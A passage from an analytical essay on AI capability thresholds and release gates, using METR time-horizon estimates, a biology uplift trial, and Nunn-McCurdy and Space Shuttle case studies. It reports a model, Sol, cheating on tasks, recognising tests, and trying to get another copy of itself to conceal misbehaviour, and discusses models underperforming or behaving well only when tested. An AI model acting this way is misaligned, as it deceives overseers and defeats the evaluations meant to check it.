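The chances in the last column are rough calculations that assume the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed. For METR's standard method, the median is 11.3 hours and the gate is 16 hours, so their natural logarithms are 2.42 and 2.77, a difference of 0.35. The 95 per cent interval, from 5 to 40 hours, is 2.08 wide on the log scale and spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.53. The gate is therefore 0.66 standard deviations above the median, with about 26 per cent of the distribution beyond it. METR's interval extends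 further above the median than below it, and using only the upper half raises the figure to about 30 per cent. A confidence interval is not strictly a probability distribution for the true value, but the approximation is good enough to show the problem.

A lab that looks only at the estimate of 11.3 hours would release the model, even though there is more than a one-in-four chance that it is already past the gate. If the lab uses the estimate that discards the cheating attempts, the model is very probably past the gate. Each method is defensible, but each has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

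METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. A lab with a launch date could defend whichever one suited it, unless it had committed to a scoring method beforehand. The lab would also need to specify the version of the test and what happens if METR revises it. In March 2026, for instance, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected earlier measurements.

METR still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was sensible given the evidence available. But judging a model by the trend assumes that the model is roughly on it, so this approach could miss a sudden jump in ability, which is what a gate is most needed to catch.

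Anthropic already faces this problem with the research threshold in version 3.4 of its policy, which a model can cross if AI doubles the pace of progress. METR based its November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic on 11 weeks' work by four researchers there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development).

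Whether Anthropic's threshold has been met depends on how fast progress would be without AI, because the threshold compares progress with that rate as well as with the past rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but not all of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for three quarters of the increase, progress without AI would now run at 1.25 times the old rate. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.25, or 1.6, which falls short of doubling. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version of METR's report, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't settle the question, although Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the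 answer.

### A biology trial and the models it judged

Thresholds for biological weapons are not numerical. *Issue Brief* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the frameworks of six member companies and finds nearly the same test in all of them. A model crosses the threshold if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological threat significantly more than other available resources do. The companies have not agreed on what "significantly" means.

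The frameworks in force in May 2025 also used different baselines: Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. If the baseline is always current tools, each new model may add only a little to what people already have, even as the total help available keeps growing. Fixing the baseline to one year prevents the standard from shifting in this way, but the comparison becomes more artificial as time passes.

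The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to watch them use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a trial in which 153 people, randomly assigned to use either AI models or the internet alone, attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

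This is some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, since reading about a procedure is clearly easier than carrying it out. But only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. A simple calculation puts the 95 per cent interval for the difference between about nine percentage points in favour of the internet and six in favour of AI, so the trial could have missed a near-doubling of the success rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

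The trial also tested models that were no longer the best by the time it came out. Lee gives METR's time-horizon estimates as about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the trial. These figures are for software, not biology, but they show how much can change while researchers recruit novices, find laboratory space, wait for cells to grow and analyse the results. If a trial found that models helped significantly, that result would also apply to newer models, which are presumably at least as helpful. But a company launching a model would want to rely on a finding of no help, which does not carry over to newer models.

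Companies therefore also use quick tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. A model can pass these without being able to help anyone in a laboratory, which is how Anthropic ended up in its "zone of ambiguity". The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence because no single evaluation is likely to be conclusive, but says it is unclear which combination would be. A slow trial could at least help companies interpret the quick tests by showing how much a model with a given score helps in practice.

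### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, hiding a tendency to misbehave, or it might perform below its real ability. In either case, running more tests would make the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

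METR found that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

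A clean result on a behaviour test can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it behaved well because it recognised the test. METR says that testing before deployment cannot distinguish the two without deep access to a company's internal systems. Monitoring a model during ordinary internal work gives better evidence, because the model has less reason to treat the work as a test. But the company must then use the model before knowing whether it is safe, so it has to rely on weaker evidence at a gate before internal use than at a gate before public release.

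### When the next model will cross

Forecasts of the next crossing usually extend a past trend, so they depend heavily on which period the forecaster uses. METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but only 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months.

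If a lab's best model has a horizon of 12 hours and its next gate is at 48 hours, the horizon must double twice. That would take 178 days at the faster rate and 392 at the slower one, so a lab that started in January would reach the gate in late June or the following January.

The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon is 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the lab needs almost 3.3 doublings to reach the 48-hour gate, which would take 290 days at the faster rate and 640 at the slower. If it is 66 hours, the top of the interval, the lab has already passed the gate. A plan that gives only a single expected date, such as "we expect to reach 48 hours in September", omits these uncertainties.

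Even when the trend is steady, equal increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their correction mainly affects older models, but they see no reason why difficulty should rise steadily with length among longer tasks either. The trend also may not carry over to other fields, which makes it a weak basis for forecasting when models will reach a biological threshold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on whether their answers are correct.

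Past forecasts have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, extended from 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025: about 5 hours by February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (5 to 66) | Probably too slow |
| A very fast 2025: 8 hours by August | GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
| AI speeds up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic: about twice the earlier pace (1.3 to 3) | Probably too slow |
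| The *AI 2027* scenario: tasks lasting months by late 2026 | 30 to 40 hours, in an estimate from capability scores | Too fast on this measure |

The two middle rows involve the same forecaster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for a very fast year, but the year turned out only somewhat faster than usual. For 2026 he expected a modest speed-up, according to thezvi, and METR found a larger one. The comparison is not exact, because METR's figure covers all of the extra progress at one company, including any from more spending. Still, Greenblatt had checked his earlier predictions against the results and adjusted them, and a year later he was off in the opposite direction.

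The accuracy of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, depends on the measure. thezvi considers the pace METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Yet Naam calculates that the scenario's figures for the length of task AI can handle were more than 100 times too high for real research work. From internal company data, he estimates that AI has an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition, because *AI 2027* used METR's scale and included a warning that real work might differ from it.

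The internal data do show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The average covers large differences between types of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. A milestone defined as "AI can do four hours of research work" could therefore already be met for some kinds of work but not for others.

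Forecasters also change their minds quickly. After METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, would happen in 2027 "after all" (Mother Jones). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thinks that some people overreacted and that many should have switched to earlier dates months before, and adds that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift a date greatly. A company that schedules its safety work around an expert forecast should expect to revise the schedule before it finishes the work.

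### How long the safeguard will take

Psychologists have found that people underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar ones ran late, an error known as the planning fallacy. The people building a safeguard may make this error too, although their own work would seem easier for them to forecast than the next generation of AI, because they know the task and control much of it.

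In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, with a best case of 27.4 days and a worst case of 48.6. The theses took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than the worst case, and only about 30 per cent of the students finished by the date they had predicted.

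So giving a range doesn't necessarily correct for optimism, since even the pessimistic end was too optimistic. The researchers found that people tend to imagine how the work will go and treat past delays as special cases. In a later experiment in the same paper, students who had to connect their forecast to their experience of similar work made more realistic predictions.

An ordinary planning error like this one can decide whether the 48-hour gate holds up a launch. Suppose the lab's engineers estimate that the safeguard will take 180 days. If AI progress follows the faster trend, the model arrives on day 178, two days before the safeguard is due. But if the engineers are as optimistic as the students, the work takes 55.5/33.9 times as long, or about 295 days. The safeguard is then 117 days late on the faster trend and 97 days early on the slower one. Nobody knows whether security engineers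 at an AI lab make errors of this size.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, developed a remedy called reference-class forecasting, based on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each overran its estimate, and places the new project within the distribution of those overruns. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes how the method entered British transport planning. For rail projects, planners had to add 40 per cent to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance.

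The method works because it ignores the details that make every project seem exceptional. But it needs a reasonable number of comparable projects, and for some AI safeguards there are none. No AI company has publicly shown that it can protect model weights against a determined state. A forecaster could use secure military networks, large upgrades of corporate security, or software projects in general as the reference class. Each would give a different answer, so the forecast still depends on the kind of judgement the method was meant to remove. Cancelled projects also tend to be missing from the data, which may make the forecast too optimistic.

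The requirements for an AI safeguard may also grow during development, because it may have to resist stronger models and better-equipped attackers by the time it is ready.

For more routine work, AI companies could build a reference class of past projects from their own records. Anthropic's roadmap is a start, but its seven closed goals are too few to give a distribution of forecast errors. A lab that logged the original estimate and finish date of every filter, monitoring system and security upgrade would soon have a better basis for forecasts than its engineers' confidence.

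### Margins, doubts and ranges

A company can allow for measurement error by setting its gate below the level it fears. In the 16-hour example, the top of METR's interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. If later measurements have similar errors, the company must act at an estimate of about 4.5 hours to keep the chance that a model has passed 16 hours unnoticed down to 2.5 per cent. That is 1.8 doublings early, or roughly 160 to 360 days, and most of the models it stopped in that time would really be below 16 hours. Acting at 8 hours would be only one doubling early, or 89 to 196 days, but a model with that estimate would still have about a 14 per cent chance of being past 16 hours.

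Another approach is to require safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. Under this rule, the lab in the example would have to act on Sol's results, because even METR's most cautious way of scoring them leaves 16 hours well within the interval. The rule gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, but it also produces the most false alarms, and their number grows as models' abilities exceed what the tests can measure. OpenAI's concern about Astra was confirmed within a month, while Anthropic's concern about Opus 4 stayed unresolved.

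How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what an alarm sets off. If it only leads to further testing or switches on an existing filter, frequent alarms do little harm beyond taking up some staff time and annoying some customers. If it halts training, a company that expects most alarms to be false will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss each one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies use tiered thresholds, so that a model triggers the milder measures well before it becomes intolerably dangerous. A company can then tolerate early triggers, provided it doesn't wait for complete proof before accepting that a model has reached the highest tier.

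A forecast range does not stop a release by itself, but a lab that expects to reach its next gate in 178 to 392 days must choose when to have the safeguard ready. Preparing for day 178 could leave the safeguard idle for up to 214 days. If the lab prepares for the midpoint, day 285, and the faster trend holds, the safeguard will be 107 days late, and the lab must delay the model or waive the gate. An idle safeguard is usually less of a problem than a delayed model or a waived gate, so the early end of the range is the better target for any safeguard that can't be built quickly.

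Ranges also make it harder to hold a company to its forecast. A company that expects to reach a threshold "between 2027 and 2031" will almost certainly be right and can begin work whenever it likes. Its forecast would be easier to judge if it published the probability it gave to each year and later compared those probabilities with what happened.

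## Cost and schedule baselines in US defence programmes

Since 1982, US law has required the Department of Defense to tell Congress when a major weapon is costing much more than the department forecast. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy led the effort to pass the law after programmes such as the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile overran their budgets. Although the Nunn-McCurdy Act covers costs rather than dangerous AI capabilities, it sets thresholds in advance, attaches legal consequences to them and has decades of results. Congress has had to amend it because programmes kept replacing their baselines.

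### How a programme gets its baseline

The Nunn-McCurdy Act covers programmes whose research and development will cost more than $525 million, or whose procurement will cost more than $3.065 billion, in 2020 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes three milestones at which these programmes need approval. After Milestone A a programme develops its technology, after Milestone B it does the detailed engineering, and after Milestone C it goes into production. For the most expensive or complex programmes, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment usually approves each step.

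Before Milestone B, the department must record the programme's planned cost, schedule and performance. This first plan is the original baseline. The current baseline is the most recent revision, or the original if the plan has not been revised.

The law uses two measures of unit cost. One divides all spending on development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the other counts only procurement spending. Both exclude inflation and the cost of operating the weapon. By some estimates, operating costs make up two-thirds or more of a weapon's lifetime cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016). A programme could therefore stay under the thresholds by choosing a design that costs less to buy but more to operate.

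A programme is in breach if either unit cost rises far enough above a baseline. The statute, available on govinfo, sets separate percentages for the two baselines.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | at least 15% | at least 30% | Report to Congress |
| Critical | at least 25% | at least 50% | Report to Congress, analysis of the causes, and termination unless the department certifies the programme |

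The law is less strict about schedules than about costs. If a major milestone slips by six months or more, the department must send Congress an extra report, but a delay alone never puts a programme at risk of termination under these rules.

### Why the law uses two baselines

For its first two decades, the law had no fixed starting point for measuring cost growth. A programme whose costs had risen could adopt a new baseline, and the department would measure later growth from there. Congress stopped programmes from avoiding a breach this way in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006, which required the department to measure growth from the original baseline as well.

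Suppose the department approves a missile at a unit cost of 100. The cost rises by 20 per cent, the department resets the baseline, and the cost rises by 20 per cent again.

| Stage | Unit cost | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at Milestone B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| First rise | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| Baseline reset | 120 | 0 | 20% |
| Second rise | 144 | 20% | 44% |

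After the second rise, the cost is 20 per cent above the current baseline and 44 per cent above the original (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Both are significant breaches, so the legal consequence is the same, but Congress learns that the cost has grown more than twice as much as it would appear from the current baseline alone. After another reset and another rise of 20 per cent, the missile would cost 172.8, which is still only a significant breach of the current baseline but a critical breach of the original.

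Smaller increases could have hidden even more cost growth. If the cost had risen by 14 per cent four times, and the current baseline had been reset after each rise, the missile would have ended up 69 per cent over its first estimate without breaching the current baseline. Under the two-baseline rule, the third rise would have been a significant breach and the fourth a critical one.

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 17 breaches in the reports for 2005, the first to use the new rule, compared with seven the year before. Thirteen of the 17 were against the original baseline. According to the department, 11 programmes that had not been in breach under the old rule now had significant breaches. These breaches came from cost growth that had occurred before the rule changed.

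In 2008 the department also restricted changes to the current baseline. It now allows them mainly at milestones, after a fully funded restructuring, or after a deviation caused by factors outside the programme manager's control. It forbids revising the baseline to avoid a breach.

Even the original baseline can change. The text on govinfo requires the department to keep it "without adjustment or revision" unless growth has passed the critical threshold, which also forces a review. In the example, the department could adopt 172.8 as the new original baseline after the third rise, and future percentages would no longer include the first 72.8 of growth.

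### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which is more than 50 years old. The programme passed Milestone B in September 2020 with an estimated cost of $77.7 billion and was due to reach initial capability in 2029.

On 18 January 2024, the Air Force notified Congress of a critical cost breach in the Sentinel missile programme. It put the cost at least 37 per cent above the 2020 estimate, according to *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of the programme. In July, the Department of Defense announced that its independent cost office estimated the cost at $140.9 billion, an increase of 81 per cent, for a version of the programme with "reasonable" modifications. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped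 Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) reports that Sentinel had been heading for about $160 billion without a restructuring. Most of the growth came from the silos, launch centres and the work of converting them, not from the missile.

The law now required the department to end Sentinel unless it certified that the programme met five conditions:

- it was essential to national security;
- no alternative would meet the military requirement at lower cost;
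- the independent cost office found the new estimates reasonable;
- it had a higher priority than the programmes that would lose money to pay for it;
- its managers could control further costs.

William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, certified all five in July. He had led the review and was also in charge of the programme's milestones. John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman, complained that the review had not covered whether the United States needed to keep its land-based missiles at current levels, as the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* reported. The second condition helps explain the omission. It concerns cheaper ways to meet the existing requirement, so a review can satisfy the law without questioning the requirement.

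LaPlante also withdrew the Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. The Air Force and its contractors continued to develop the missile, the launch systems and the command centres during the restructuring, according to Air Force News Service's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed Sentinel and several other large programmes under a single manager, now General Dale White, to speed up decisions.

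In February 2026 the Air Force said it would finish the restructuring and obtain a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year, with an initial capability in the early 2030s. GAO was less confident, reporting that the cost remained uncertain and that the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design or its delivery schedule, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). GAO also said the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028, and that the Air Force might have to keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. But it saw the breach as a chance to correct earlier mistakes in the design and requirements.

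The new cost estimate was then delayed too. White told senators in the spring that it would be complete in the summer (Defense Daily, *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*), but the figures were still not ready in September (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). The design was still changing. In October, Hadley (2026) described a possible land purchase under the revised construction plan in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*.

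The missile itself made more visible progress. Stassis (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* that the Air Force assembled an inert version upright and expected to begin flight tests in 2027, earlier than GAO's date. On 2 December, Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* relayed a Northrop Grumman statement that the Air Force had approved those tests. The new Milestone B decision was due by the end of that month but seems not to have come by then.

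When LaPlante withdrew the approval, Sentinel also lost its baselines. For more than two years, it has had a target date and a provisional cost but no approved plan for judging whether it is late or over budget. When a new plan is approved, the law will allow the department to treat the new cost estimate as the original. If that estimate were $141 billion and the number of missiles stayed the same, the cost could rise to about $176 billion, more than double the 2020 figure, before Sentinel had another critical breach.

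### How many programmes breach and how many end

Between 1997 and 2009, 47 of 134 major programmes (about a third) had a breach, and 18 of the 47 had more than one. The three available counts cover overlapping periods.

| Period | Breaches | Of which critical | Breaches per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 74 | 39 | 5.7 | GAO |
| 2007–2015 | 37 | 24 | 4.1 | Congressional Research Service, 2016 |
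| Ten years from 2012 | 24 | 12 | 2.4 | Congressional Research Service, 2025 |

Few of these breaches ended a programme. GAO found only two programmes that the department had declined to certify, the Navy Area missile defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. Five others ended after a breach, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. The Congressional Research Service counts one of those five, the VH-71 presidential helicopter, as a termination following a critical breach, and also counts a family of army radios. GAO or the Congressional Research Service thus links four terminations to a breach, compared with roughly 50 critical breaches between 1997 and 2015, or about one in 13. If breaches also ended the other four of GAO's five uncertain cases, the total would be eight.

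In 2009, Congress tried to make terminations more common. Until then, the department had to certify a programme with a critical breach or risk losing money for it. Since then, the default has been to terminate such a programme unless the department certifies it. Of the four terminations clearly linked to a breach, two came before the change and two after, which is too few to show whether the change made a difference. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concludes in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that the mechanism is not working.

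### What the threat of a breach changes

Congress hoped that the original baseline would encourage more realistic estimates at the start of a programme. But a low estimate makes a programme easier to approve, and the official who proposed it may have moved on before costs breach the baseline. In 2006 Gary Payton, an Air Force deputy under secretary, said that a low estimate leads to a low budget, contractors bid below the budget, and the department discovers the real cost five to ten years later. In 2008 GAO reported that initial development cost estimates were often too low, in some cases by 30 to 40 per cent. A later RAND study found that programmes with extreme cost growth had typically passed Milestone B too early. A threshold that applies after the milestone cannot correct a plan that was unrealistic when the department approved it.

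The law has done more for disclosure. Since 2009 the department has had to investigate the root cause of each critical breach, and some of these investigations have contradicted the programme's explanation. The department first attributed the breach on the DDG-1000 destroyer to a cut in the order from ten ships to three. Investigators also cited the ship's dependence on ten new technologies, four of which were immature when the programme began. The Army attributed a breach in its Apache helicopter upgrade mainly to a decision to add 56 new aircraft, but independent estimates indicated that the programme would have had a critical breach even without them.

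Disclosure still depends on who makes the estimate. There were eleven breaches in 2001, nine of them critical, partly because a new administration chose to fund several programmes at higher, independent estimates. A jump in breaches can therefore mean that officials have become more honest about costs rather than worse at controlling them. Sentinel's reported cost growth also rose from at least 37 per cent to 81 per cent after the department's review.

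Unit cost is also sometimes a poor measure of cost growth. The Air Force cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the unit cost rose by 17 per cent and triggered a breach. Congress has since allowed programmes to keep their milestone approval when a critical breach results mainly from a change in quantity. The measure can also miss real growth. By 2016, the estimated costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 23 and 24 per cent, but the department counted them as part of a larger programme that had not breached. When GAO applied the thresholds to research and development costs alone, it found 13 more programmes that would have been in breach in 2009.

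Congress may learn of a breach too late to do much about it. John Tower, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee when Nunn proposed the reports in 1981, compared them to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". More than half of the breaches between 2007 and 2015 came after production had begun, when the department had already spent most of the development money. The certification can come 255 days or more after a manager first reasonably suspects a critical breach.

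The law's defenders can argue that terminations are a poor measure of its effect. McCurdy expected the prospect of a bad reaction from Congress, the public or the White House budget office to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its cost. If it does, managers control costs or drop weak programmes before reaching the threshold, and those cases never appear in the statistics. The department has tried to encourage this with an internal "trip wire", a review of some programmes when their costs reach 10 per cent over the current baseline or 25 per cent over the original. The fall from 5.7 breaches a year to 2.4 is consistent with such a deterrent effect.

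The Congressional Research Service lists other possible reasons for the decline, including tighter budgets, fewer new programmes, better cost estimates and more stable leadership, and says few analysts credit the law itself. The early action that the law's defenders hope for can be hard to tell from evasion. A Marine Corps programme cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z helicopters from 105 to 58, and its manager reportedly said the purpose was to avoid a critical breach. Cutting an order could be a sensible response to rising costs, but this cut also meant that Congress might not hear about them.

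The evidence suggests that the law exposes cost growth, though often late. It is doubtful whether the law improves estimates, and it has rarely stopped a programme. The certification often works like a waiver, except that a named official has to sign it, meet published conditions and accept a restructuring in return.

### Baselines that companies set for themselves

An AI company could adopt the two-baseline rule without legislation. When it releases a model, it could report how the model fares under both the current and first versions of its policy. Assessing the model only against the previous version would repeat the mistake Congress corrected in 2006, because small changes to a threshold can add up to a large one. Anthropic, for example, redefined its AI research threshold in July 2026. Assessing a model against the preceding version would not have shown whether it crossed the lower research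 threshold that the company had removed in February.

Such a comparison would be less exact than the Pentagon's. Costs in constant dollars share one scale, so anyone can add up successive increases. A company may change a capability threshold's wording, its tests and the danger it describes, and nobody can express the total change as a percentage. Assessors could still answer "yes", "no" or "cannot rule out" for each version of the threshold, provided the company keeps the old tests usable.

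AI companies could also adopt other parts of the system. A company could forbid changes to a threshold while a model that might cross it is waiting for approval, much as the Pentagon forbids revising a baseline to avoid a breach. It could set a lower threshold that triggers a review while there is still time to build safeguards. If it decided to go ahead after a model crossed the main threshold, it could require a named executive to certify that a published list of conditions had been met.

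The separation of roles would be much harder to copy, because at an AI company the same leadership can set a threshold, judge whether a model has crossed it and rewrite it afterwards. In US defence programmes, Congress set the thresholds and can refuse funding. When a programme overruns its budget, officials outside the programme office decide what happens next. A senior official in its military service determines whether there is a breach, a separate office estimates the new cost, and the under secretary decides whether to certify the programme. This separation is incomplete because the department that wants the weapon also certifies the need for it, which probably helps explain why terminations are so rare.

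A release gate would not necessarily fail as often as the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which has led to few terminations. The Act's penalty is cancelling a programme on which the department may have spent billions, and few officials would believe that threat for a weapon like Sentinel. A release gate usually requires only a delay until the safeguards are ready, which a company can accept without giving up the model.

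## Launch reviews and schedule pressure in the Space Shuttle programme

NASA approved the launch of two Space Shuttles with known faults, even though failing a launch review would only have meant a delay. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. Both faults had appeared on earlier flights, contrary to the original design requirements, and reviewers had decided that it was safe to keep flying.

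### Readiness reviews and launch constraints

NASA used a flight readiness review to decide whether a shuttle was ready to launch, as described in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates, and then the programme manager in Houston did. A senior official at headquarters chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. A management team met the day before launch to deal with any new issues.

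A launch constraint was a recorded problem that blocked the next flight. A 1980 rule at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's booster rockets, made every open problem with a critical part a constraint until staff had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. A manager could also waive a constraint for a particular launch. This system is sound on paper, because a known danger stops the launch unless a named person decides otherwise.

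### Six waivers for the booster seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At every joint, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, stopped the burning gas from escaping. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring.

By the end of 1982, Marshall had accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint flexed under pressure. The failure of a single ring could therefore destroy the shuttle, which violated a programme rule requiring a backup. Headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next flight. According to the Rogers Commission, two NASA officials said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

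When the damage recurred in February 1984, engineers calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches. Marshall relied on that margin of less than 6 per cent to record that the damage was not a constraint on later launches. Under the 1980 rule, staff should have asked whether the problem would happen again. Marshall acknowledged in its entry that it might, but argued that the seal would survive.

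In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The backup ring had held, but hot gas had begun to burn it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the joint. He also had the authority to waive it, and did so for the next six flights.

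| Flight | Launch | Damage to booster seals found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on a nozzle ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | A nozzle ring burned in two places |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | None |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | A nozzle ring burned; gas past the primary ring in two joints between segments |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Rings burned in both nozzles; gas past one of them |
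| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | A nozzle ring and a ring between segments burned; gas past another nozzle ring |

Mulloy's reason for the waivers was that he and his colleagues blamed the April failure on a weak leak check. At a test pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the putty that shielded the rings could hide a bad seal, so they raised the pressure to 200. But the higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-seal problems rose from 12 per cent at the original test pressure to 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200.

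Mulloy told the commission that a launch constraint obliged him to present the latest findings at the readiness review and show that they fell within past experience. He understood it to require a discussion before each launch, but not a repair.

The constraint also never covered the joints between segments, and the failure of one of those joints destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that when the damage model failed for the nozzle, Marshall should have doubted its model for the other joints too. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager in Houston, but neither he nor headquarters knew of this one. The Rogers Commission found a handwritten note on the problem record that the project manager could lift the constraint.

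In December 1985 Brian Russell, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked for the seal problem to be closed, although Thiokol was still working on a solution. He told the commission that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed, and that he wrote the request "because I was asked to do it". On 23 January 1986 Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the closure was an error and that he considered the constraint still in force but waived for Challenger. But Challenger flew five days after the closure with neither the constraint nor a waiver in its review papers.

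### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so the rings might not close the gap as a joint opened. In a bench test at 50°F, a ring had not regained contact after ten minutes. That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, told NASA by telephone that his engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any previous flight.

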